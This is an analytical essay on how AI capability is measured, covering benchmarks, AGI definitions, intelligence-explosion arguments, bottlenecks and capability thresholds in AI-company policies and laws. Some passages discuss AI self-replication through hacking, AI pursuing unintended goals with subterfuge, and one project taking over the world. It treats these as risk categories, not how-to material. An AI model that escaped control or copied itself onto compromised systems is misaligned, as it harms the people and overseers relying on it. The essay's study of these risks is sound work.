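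In November, Epoch AI tested the two companies' next models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. They tended to rely on their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people. If the second round was as small as the first, a few tasks could account for the 17-point gap, but the gap still suggests that models with the same index can differ in ways that matter to an employer. A small lead can also reverse between benchmarks in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but behind it, 164 to 167, on software engineering.

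In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with humans by abilities instead of jobs. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. Their test covers ten equally weighted abilities adapted from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll classification, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. They gave GPT-4 a total score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

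Each ability contributes at most a tenth of the total, so being far better than people at mathematics adds nothing. A system with 100 percent would match or beat the reference adult on every ability. Below 100 percent, the total doesn't show how uneven the profile is. A system that scored 57 percent on every ability would have the same total as GPT-5, but it would be mediocre throughout and have little else in common with GPT-5. A reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article pointed to an alternative rule that penalises uneven profiles and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent. Multiplying the ten levels instead of adding them would give it zero.

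A list of human abilities may leave out skills that nearly all people have and some machines lack, because psychologists found these abilities by factor analysis, which misses whatever everyone has in common. The ADeLe Team, which developed another way of measuring AI models, points out that a scale fitted to one generation of models can shift for the same reason when the next arrives. Epoch AI refits its whole index as new results come in, and it has published scores of both 164 and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1.

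ADeLe (AI evaluation with Demand Levels) fixes its scales in advance. It uses written criteria to rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities, such as attention and comprehension, and then records how a model's success falls as each demand rises. With 15 models, these profiles helped predict which questions each model would get right, even on unfamiliar tasks. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the method gave the first a higher chance of success in 73 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the model. The ADeLe Team hopes the same abilities apply to people and animals. But fixed criteria don't guarantee that the scales work the same way for people and machines, because a picture rated easy under the criteria may be easy only for people. Researchers would have to check whether people's success falls along the same curves.

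### What counts as the system

A model's profile also depends on how people run it. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task when it topped an index of nine test suites. That is about $35 an hour, enough to hire a person for some kinds of work. At those settings it needed more than four minutes to begin its answer, so it would have produced almost nothing under a one-minute limit. Performance and speed can also improve together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes.

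Tools can also change a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules the player must discover. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, notes that the test used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison ran under less favourable conditions. Although the adapter makes the comparison with older models less fair, it may make the comparison with people fairer, because people also remember what they were just thinking.

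Running many copies of a model improves some abilities and worsens others. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10 percent of the time, its attempts are independent and someone can check the answers. Then 22 copies will produce at least one correct solution 90 percent of the time. If nobody can check, the copies might vote. On a question with two possible answers, if 101 copies are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Voting therefore makes a model's abilities more uneven by widening the gap between the questions it usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

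People's scores also depend on how they are tested. The Policy Lab used a human score of 35 percent for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. That is the share of problems that teams totalling about 40 people solved between them in four and a half hours, with internet access. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of the benchmark, according to the newsletter Latent Space. But the questions and time limits differed, so the 63-point gap doesn't measure how much better the model is than a mathematician. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same budget of time and money and let each spend it as it liked. The ranking could still change with the budget, for instance if people gained more from an extra week than machines did.

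### Whether the human lead is disappearing

People have lost several of their remaining leads over AI during 2026. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. The SimpleBench Team have crossed out a claim on their website that people did better than every AI model, including one that scored 81.9 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, called this effectively human parity in a statement that OpenAI published. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its base difficulty. Epoch AI removed a chart-making task from its work test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably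 in one try.

Such examples can mislead, because people who build benchmarks choose tasks that models currently fail and have plenty of room to improve on. A run of mastered benchmarks therefore doesn't show how many tasks people still do better. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias and can overstate the human lead, because a question had to defeat a model to be included. Someone who looks hard enough for a task that people do better will probably keep finding one for some time, even if such tasks are becoming rare.

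A fixed list of tasks avoids both problems if developers don't train for it. The Remote Labor Index is a list of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a model's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the share of projects on which the best AI system meets this standard has risen from 2.5 to 15.8 percent since the index began. The human lead on this list is shrinking, but professionals still did better on more than four projects in five.

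The Policy Lab forecasts that, if recent trends continue, the best models will reach the level of domain experts on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and of top performers by mid-2028, and will pass committees of experts at agentic work by mid-2027. They would then be ahead of every human tier on the three abilities for which the lab made forecasts. However, the lab's 95 percent ranges are several years wide, and some extend to 2035. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, which came out after the study, suggests that the date for puzzles could be too late. Even models that passed every tier on these three abilities would not necessarily surpass humans on every task, because each ability summarizes many tests, and a model could have the higher overall score while still failing at a task such as counting mugs.

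In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, with important gaps in many of those tasks. He thinks these gaps no longer consist of simple mistakes. Kelly and colleagues still found simple mistakes in the best models, but on only 2 to 4 percent of questions chosen to provoke them, so a user might rarely notice them. Mollick's definition and the lab's four abilities both leave out physical work and dealing with other people. A machine could therefore beat a nurse on all four abilities and still be worse at most of her job.

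## What an intelligence explosion requires

A machine may only have to surpass people at designing AI to start an intelligence explosion. If so, the argument for an explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, but it does require a way to rank machines as AI designers and some reason to think that good designers will be good at other things too.

### Good's argument step by step

Good made the argument in a few sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its steps are:

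1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can design a better one in turn, and so on.
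6. Machines leave human intelligence far behind.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) states step 4, which Good left to the reader. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it can improve on the best machine that people can design.

Step 1 is the claim that a machine will dominate all humans, but the later steps require less. They would still follow if the machine surpassed everyone at designing machines but was very bad at poetry. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start with a system far below the human level overall, as long as it could improve itself.

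In steps 3 to 5, "better" has to mean better at designing machines. If it meant better at chess, the ultraintelligent machine might produce a brilliant chess player that can't design anything, and the series would end. These steps therefore require only a ranking by design ability, not a ranking of minds as a whole.

Step 6 needs much more. Suppose each of these three machines designed the next:

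| Machine | Design | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 |

Each machine is better at design than its maker and worse at vision, so none dominates another. If people score 7 at vision, the series starts ahead of them and ends behind. Good's reasoning about design would be correct at every step, yet the machines would not leave people behind at everything.

### An explosion without "intelligence"

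Chalmers wanted an argument for an intelligence explosion that would work even if there is no such thing as general intelligence. He replaced general intelligence with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more. His example is programming ability. *H* is something people care about, such as the ability to do science, and it has to rise when *G* rises far enough.

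Let *G*(*x*) be a system's level of *G*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* in any system that *x* could create. Two conditions make *G* self-amplifying. People must be able to create a system with more *G* than they have, and for any systems *a* and *b* later in the series, with *a* ahead of *b*,

*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

Suppose people have an intelligence level of 100 and the best machine they can create has a level of 110. That machine has 1.1 times their level, so it can create one with a level of at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The level grows by at least 10 percent in each generation and passes a hundred times the human level within 49 generations.

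Chalmers calls the assumption behind this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most promising one for an opponent to attack. An endless series of better designers is not enough for an explosion, because the gains could shrink. If a gain of 10 percent led to a gain of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, every machine would still be better than its maker, but the level would never get much past 121 percent of where it started.

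The claim about *H* is that any level of *H*, however high, will be reached once *G* is high enough. This would follow automatically if all abilities rose and fell together, but if abilities form only a partial order, the claim needs separate evidence. The three machines in the table illustrate how it could be false. Most of what people hope for or fear from an explosion, such as cures and weapons, depends on this claim, because self-amplification alone produces only machines that are better at designing their successors. Chalmers considers it an open question how strongly capacities are correlated. He finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would rise with *G* than that the capacity to be happy would. The positive correlations between AI models' benchmark scores are some evidence for the claim, though they may exist only because developers work on every skill at once.

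He also gives a weaker version of the claim, in which the designer doesn't need *H* if it can create other systems that have it. The third machine in the table could design a separate machine with excellent vision, and the two together might surpass people at both abilities even though neither does so alone. This works best where results are easy to check. A designer with poor vision can test a vision system on pictures that people have already labelled, but nobody has a similar set of correct answers for testing political judgement.

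### Getting better at everything

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the word "intelligence" obscures how many things would have to improve. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness". She uses it to improve her health, wealth and work habits, which helps her improve the theory further, and she ends up ruling the world. The story sounds silly because "betterness" is only a name for many good qualities that no single method produces. Hanson argued that "intelligence" is also a name for many useful mental abilities. Making a system smarter all round means improving a wide range of them, and there is rarely a quick way to do that. The one exception he allowed was removing a handicap. For example, when a drug that clouds someone's thinking wears off, many of her abilities improve at once.

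In a 2014 post about Bostrom's book, Hanson added an explanation of *g* much like Thomson's, with brain modules in place of bonds. He argued that a system that could innovate in many fields would need thousands of good modules, and he couldn't see how one small project would improve so many of them faster than the rest of the world combined.

One reply is that brains and computers have mechanisms that engineers might improve, whereas betterness has none, since nothing makes both a cup of tea and a planet better. Google's later experiment with PaLM 2 provided some evidence for this by showing that enlarging a model improves its performance on many different tests, the kind of general gain that Hanson thought rare. But a larger model needs more chips, which a small project has to buy from the same suppliers as everyone else.

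Hanson accepts that machines will eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that the whole economy may then grow much faster. He disputes that a single project could go from obscurity to ruling the world within weeks. His argument is a good reason to doubt such a sudden takeover, but it doesn't count against an explosion spread over many companies and several years.

### Whether harder ideas stop the process

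Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may come close to the human level, but doubts that machine intelligence would then grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Exponential growth can be slow, since at 2 percent a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns against extending such curves, citing a well-known 1960 model in which world population becomes infinite in 2026.

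He expects AI research to slow down because good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put far more money and people into research as research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

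This evidence counts less against an explosion than it seems to, because an explosion would also increase the supply of researchers. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates Good's thesis in these terms. Its abstract, reproduced in the forum post *New report*, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a system gains by using its thinking to build better minds.

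Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought developed a version of this argument in 2025 that needs no new hardware. Better software lets the same chips do more AI research, which produces better software. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever the total amount of research done so far doubles. If AI systems do all the research, its speed is proportional to software efficiency. Writing *I* for the total research so far, and choosing convenient units, we get

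d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*r*.

Each doubling of *I* then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. With *r* = 1.2, that is 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into 7.7 years, so in practice progress would accelerate until the software neared some physical limit. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress slows. In both cases, each further 1 percent improvement takes more research than the one before, but these diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to push *r* below 1.

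Chips doubled in performance about 21 times while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings, so *r* was about 5. If chips could have done all the research needed to improve themselves, progress would have accelerated despite the eighteen-fold fall in productivity. They couldn't, and AI software may have a very different *r*. Davidson and colleagues thought it was probably a little above 1 but were very unsure. Thorstad asks for strong evidence before anyone accepts such extraordinary growth. An uncertain estimate so close to 1 doesn't provide that evidence, but it doesn't justify confidence that an explosion won't happen either.

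### Bottlenecks

The equation assumes that AI systems do all the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 hours and that AI does 90 of them a hundred times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, the other 10 stay as they are, and the project takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9 times faster. If AI speeds up 99 hours, the project takes 1.99 hours, about 50 times faster. In general, if a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

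1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Amdahl's law limits how much machines can speed up research. If they do a fraction *f* of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*), however fast they are. When they do 90 percent of the work, the limit is tenfold. That would still fit ten years of research into one, but it would happen only once. Further improvements in the machines would add almost nothing until they could take over some of the remaining work.

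Amdahl's law assumes that a research project needs every kind of work, but that researchers can spend the time they save on the fast parts working on the slow ones. This places it between two simpler models of research. In a weighted sum, each kind of work is valuable by itself, so a huge gain in one can make up for a lack of gain in another. In a weakest-link process, every project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work and nobody can move from the fast parts to the slow ones, so the slowest part limits the speed of the whole project.

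| Share of work sped up 100 times | Weighted sum | Amdahl's law | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 90.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 99% | 99.0 | 50.3 | 1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Which designer counts as better also depends on whether abilities add up or the weakest one sets the limit. Suppose designing AI takes ideas, programming and judgement about experiments, and a machine's levels in these are 9, 9 and 2 while a person's are 6, 6 and 6. The machine leads 20 to 18 if the levels add up, but trails 2 to 6 if the weakest one decides. Design combines several abilities, though I. J. Good treated it as one, so ranking designers is difficult for the same reason as ranking minds.

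This difficulty is easier to resolve than the one about intelligence. People have to choose how much each ability counts towards intelligence, but they can discover how skills combine to produce a working AI system by seeing what different researchers manage to build. If a machine's weakest essential skill limits what it can design, each machine has to improve on its maker's weakest essential skill, and a series that neglects any of these skills will eventually stall. *G* could then amplify itself only if several different abilities rose together, so the claim about design would depend on part of the claim about correlated abilities.

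Computing power is the most serious bottleneck for Forethought's argument. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a software explosion by definition uses roughly the chips that already exist. If experiments can't speed up, they will limit the overall speedup, as the ten unchanged hours did. Defenders reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that better researchers learn more from each experiment and can run more of them at small scale. These replies are plausible for ideas that work the same way in small and large models, but weaker for ideas that researchers can only test by training a model as large as the best existing ones.

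### AI research by AI in 2026

AI's measured effects on productivity are much smaller than we would expect from machines with today's strengths if research were a weighted sum. Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the time horizons of the best models, the length of task they can complete half the time, rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, METR's studies found that AI changed software engineers' productivity by between −20 and +20 percent. By Amdahl's law, productivity would rise by 20 percent if AI did one sixth of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged.

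Epoch AI's tests of models on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its output limit for a key finding, and good programming didn't make up for the mistake, because a wrong setting can ruin an experiment however well the rest is done.

A computer can check even a very long proof if it is written in a language like Lean, which removes a bottleneck in mathematics. Some AI research is similar. For example, when someone tries to make a program run faster without changing its output, a machine can check the result in seconds. A machine can't check as easily whether a question is worth an expensive training run.

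This evidence fits Amdahl's law better than a weighted sum. It doesn't support a strict weakest-link rule, because people can step in where a model is weak. The productivity studies are also limited, because they are about software engineering in general, don't cover the newest models, and may miss benefits that engineers take in the form of more pleasant work. Lewis reports that some engineers no longer write code by hand, a change that hardly shows in the measurements.

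Small gains now are also weak evidence about what comes later. In the table above, raising the machines' share of the work from 50 to 90 percent increases the speed-up from 2 to 9, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent increases the speed-up from 9 to 50. If machines took over research at a steady rate, most of the acceleration would come at the end. While gains are still modest, progress might be headed for a stall at the last bottleneck, or machines might be about to remove it.

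### Why capability has no good y-axis

People often say that AI capability, or intelligence itself, is growing exponentially. That is a claim about the shape of a curve, so it needs a vertical axis on which equal distances mean equal gains. Chalmers acknowledged that if his own argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. For example, the levels 100, 110 and 121 grow by 10 percent each time, but their base-10 logarithms, 2.000, 2.041 and 2.083, rise in equal steps and so by a shrinking percentage. The proportionality thesis is therefore true on the first scale and false on the second, even though the machines and their order are the same. Chalmers proposes using only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. That excludes absurd scales but doesn't settle whether to use logarithms.

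Real data raise the same question. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon, in minutes, is roughly

exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58),

where capability is their estimate from benchmark scores. Starting from GPT-4's level of 1.60 and adding 0.55 units a year, the pace of the best models, the two measures would develop as follows:

| Year | Capability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
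| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours |

Capability rises in a straight line, while the time horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year. Whether this looks like steady progress or an explosion depends on which measure is plotted.

Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for Forethought, argues that neither axis measures capability itself. The spacing of benchmark-based scores depends on the curve that statisticians choose to fit. Time horizons have real units, but treating them as amounts of capability has the odd implication that a single update, from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes), was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suspects that time horizons grow exponentially because people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder for them. A child may take thousands of times longer than a mathematician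 to solve a problem without being thousands of times worse at mathematics.

He accepts that talk of large and small gains can be meaningful, because people can often rank gaps they can't measure. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Judgements like this may be enough to say that one AI model was a bigger advance than another, but they are too coarse to distinguish exponential growth from linear growth.

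Thorstad finds the same problem in the claim that machine intelligence has grown 33 million-fold in fifty years. The claim is true if intelligence means the number of components on a chip, which has doubled about every two years. But by that measure, a further thousandfold increase may not be very impressive, since the previous 33 million-fold increase didn't produce a superintelligence.

### Measuring effects instead

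Researchers could measure what AI systems do instead of measuring their intelligence. Lewis thinks economic effects are the least bad option, because money has a unit and people already know why they care about unemployment. For an intelligence explosion, the natural measure is research output, such as how quickly researchers reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. Computing power has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that the amount needed has halved. Forethought's *r* relies on a measure of this kind and doesn't require a unit of intelligence.

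Such measures capture something narrower than overall capability. As Lewis points out, a model that needs a tenth of the computing power to match an older one isn't therefore ten times as capable. Efficiency may also improve at different rates for different skills. Each skill would then have its own *r*, and under a weakest-link process the lowest could determine the overall pace. Extrapolation can be unreliable even when a quantity has clear units. A commenter on Lewis's essay observed that, if the trend in Anthropic's revenue continued, in about three years the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy combined.

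Another way to avoid the problem is to compare calendar time. Suppose human researchers took four years to get from one AI model to a much better one, and AI researchers starting from the same place could have done it in four months. The AI researchers would be twelve times faster on any scale of capability, because both groups made the same advance. Squaring the capability scores or taking their logarithms wouldn't change either duration. But if the first of two successive advances took four years and the second took four months, we can't tell whether progress sped up unless we know how the advances compare in size.

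This comparison gets harder as machines move ahead of people. Once machines reach results that people would have needed decades to find, nobody can observe how long people would have taken. An estimate such as "thirty years of progress in one" then depends on a forecast of what human researchers would have done.

### What remains under a partial order

Good's series of ever better designers doesn't depend on an overall ranking of minds, because each machine has to be better than the last only at designing machines. The machines' abilities can also be very uneven, provided that the weak ones aren't essential to research. But this doesn't establish how quickly each machine would follow the last, or how far the process would go.

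The prediction that people will fall behind in a particular field, such as biology or persuasion, can also hold without a single scale of intelligence. It needs evidence that as machines get better at designing AI, they also get better at that field or can build other systems that are better at it. Each field needs its own evidence, which will probably be strongest where machines can check their own results. A group of specialised systems might then surpass people in every field that matters, even if no single system did.

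A machine that is better at designing AI is not necessarily better at everything else. The claim that intelligence will grow exponentially is also unjustified unless its defenders say what they are measuring and why their units are the right ones. Yudkowsky's expectation that AI will pass quickly through the human range is doubtful in its original form, because it assumes that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is short. A machine with uneven abilities can reach the human range in one skill years before it does so in another.

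Davis predicted that without a single number for intelligence, the case that AI would pass rapidly from human to superhuman would become much weaker. He was partly right. Bostrom's offer to use an ability profile preserves the idea of a superintelligence but doesn't show how quickly one would arrive. Forethought's argument can support a claim about speed without that number, but only if AI research has an *r* above 1 and no lasting bottleneck. Nobody has yet established either condition.

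## What capability thresholds require

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a law or company policy requires extra safeguards. Such a rule can be written in a form that doesn't depend on a single scale of ability, although the word "threshold" suggests one.

### A threshold without a line

If intelligence were a single number, a threshold would be one point, and every system at or above it would count as dangerous. If each system instead has a profile of levels on different abilities, a threshold is a set of dangerous profiles. Rule-makers normally assume that if one profile is dangerous, so is any other that is at least as good on every ability. They can then describe the whole set by listing only the dangerous profiles that would become harmless if any one level were lowered.

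Suppose systems have levels from 0 to 10 in biology, hacking and AI research, and there are two minimal dangerous profiles. One is (8,0,0), because a system that good at biology could help someone make a weapon even if it could do nothing else. The other is (0,6,5), because a system with those levels could break into computers and would know enough about AI to run and improve copies of itself there. A system is dangerous if its levels are at least as high as those of one of these profiles in all three abilities.

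| System | Biology | Hacking | AI research | Average | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology model | 9 | 2 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Hacking model | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| Generalist | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | No |

The generalist has the highest average but is the only harmless system, because it falls one level short of the first profile in biology and one level short of the second in hacking. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no single set of weights puts both of the other models above the generalist. The biology model ranks above it only if biology counts more than one and a half times as much as hacking, and the hacking model does only if hacking counts more than four times as much as biology.

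A cautious regulator could still use the average by setting the cutoff at 2.7, the lower of the two minimal profiles' averages. Every dangerous system would reach that cutoff, because every dangerous system matches or exceeds a minimal profile on every ability. Many harmless systems, such as (3,3,3), would reach it too. The regulator could therefore use the average to choose which systems to test more closely, but would still need those tests to tell which ones are dangerous.

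The list of minimal profiles can get very long. Three abilities with 11 levels each allow at most 91 minimal profiles, but ten such abilities allow up to about a billion, so rule-makers can write the list down only if each danger depends on a few abilities. The assumption that more ability never makes a system safer can also fail, because a model that is better at finding software flaws also helps people fix them.

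### Compute as a stand-in

Some laws base their thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the cutoff. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, sets its cutoff at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

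Training computation is measured on a single scale with a true zero, and developers can estimate it before they have a model to test. But it doesn't measure ability, and the amount needed for a given ability changes. If better methods halve that amount every year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10²⁴, which a cutoff fixed at 10²⁵ would miss.

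Neither law treats the operation count as a full measure of danger. SB 53 uses it to pick out developers, who must then publish how they decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. The law lets them set the thresholds. Companies had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU AI Act.

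### Thresholds for each domain

The companies' frameworks set separate thresholds for different dangers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

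Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind. Because these definitions refer to what people could do with the model's help, they are meaningful without a unit of biological skill, but they are also expensive to test.

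Most of these thresholds resemble (8,0,0), with one high level and no other requirement. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is more like (0,6,5). It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. None of these has to be extreme. Access and reliance aren't abilities, so the same model could cross the threshold at one company but not at another.

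Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that verdicts on a single model can differ by capability. The company treats the model as past the lower weapons threshold but not the higher one, and considers it far from able to replace its researchers. On every hacking test in the document, the model did at least as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model. The policy's table has no threshold for hacking, although Anthropic tests for it and adds safeguards against misuse.

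Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop development. The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The current version recommends that all developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development when it has a clear lead over competitors.

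### A general index as an alarm

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. The doubling is measured against whichever is faster, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally gain as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computation, they would now gain as much as they would from an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

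Anthropic looks for such a change with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In April, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos Preview to distinguish this version from the public one. According to the summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Anthropic fits one straight line to scores before a chosen date and another to scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

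For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen (summary of the system card's evaluations, *Section 2*). The ratio also depends on the spacing of the index, which can't be determined from benchmark data, so a ratio near 2 justifies investigation but doesn't prove that a model has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses calendar time instead. AI can meet its highest threshold for self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. This avoids choosing a scale for the index, but someone still has to judge which advances are equivalent.

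Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold refers to the speed of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making the staff's work four times faster would make AI progress only about 1.75 times faster. By that estimate, a company's staff could work four times faster without the company crossing the threshold.

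Anthropic said in September that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the speedup is above or below 2. Outsiders also have limited means of checking. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February, lists some results of the company's monitoring for acceleration as evidence the public can't see.

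In this role, the index is meant to detect skill at AI research by its effect on all other abilities. It could miss automated research that improved only a few skills, because the average would barely move. It also gives a late warning, since a change in slope becomes clear only after several releases.

### What a general measure adds and what it hides

A general index takes little work to compute because it can combine existing test results. A realistic test of whether a model helps people develop a weapon requires teams of experts working for days. An index built from many benchmarks also keeps rising after models master some of them, so it can show a change in pace that no single test would. *Over eight months of progress in two* used the ECI in this way to argue that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

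Developers can't raise a broad index much by training for one test. If a hundred benchmarks count equally, a 20-point gain on one adds only 0.2 points to the average. Developers could still train for many of the tests at once, which is one reason to keep questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60 percent of its new index on evaluations with private questions or answers.

The most important argument for a general measure is that, unlike a list of domain thresholds, it can help evaluators anticipate dangers nobody has listed. Suppose an untested ability correlates with the index at 0.8 across models. A model two standard deviations above average on the index would be expected to score 1.6 standard deviations above average on that ability. If scores are normally distributed, it has a 99.6 percent chance of being above average there.

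The main argument against a general measure is that it hides a model's strongest abilities, as the average did for the biology model. The score also depends on which tests it includes. When Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in its index in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) grew from 3 points to 12. A legal threshold on the index would have to fix the list of tests, and developers would then know which tests to train for.

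These arguments support using a general measure to decide when to examine a model more closely, and domain tests to determine what it can do. This works only if the cutoff on the general measure is low enough to catch specialised models. A specialised model can have a very low average score, so regulators would also need a separate rule for models trained for dangerous work.

### Bans on superintelligence

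Proposals to prohibit superintelligence put the threshold much higher. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, targets AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Like the definitions by Good and Bostrom, this definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence.

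"Essentially all" allows exceptions, so many different profiles can just meet the threshold. If there are 100 tasks and a machine may fall short on five, it has to surpass everyone on the other 95, and there are about 75 million ways to choose those 95. To check whether a machine meets the threshold, we only need to count the tasks on which it surpasses everyone. But that count depends on how finely someone divides the tasks, as with "virtually all domains".

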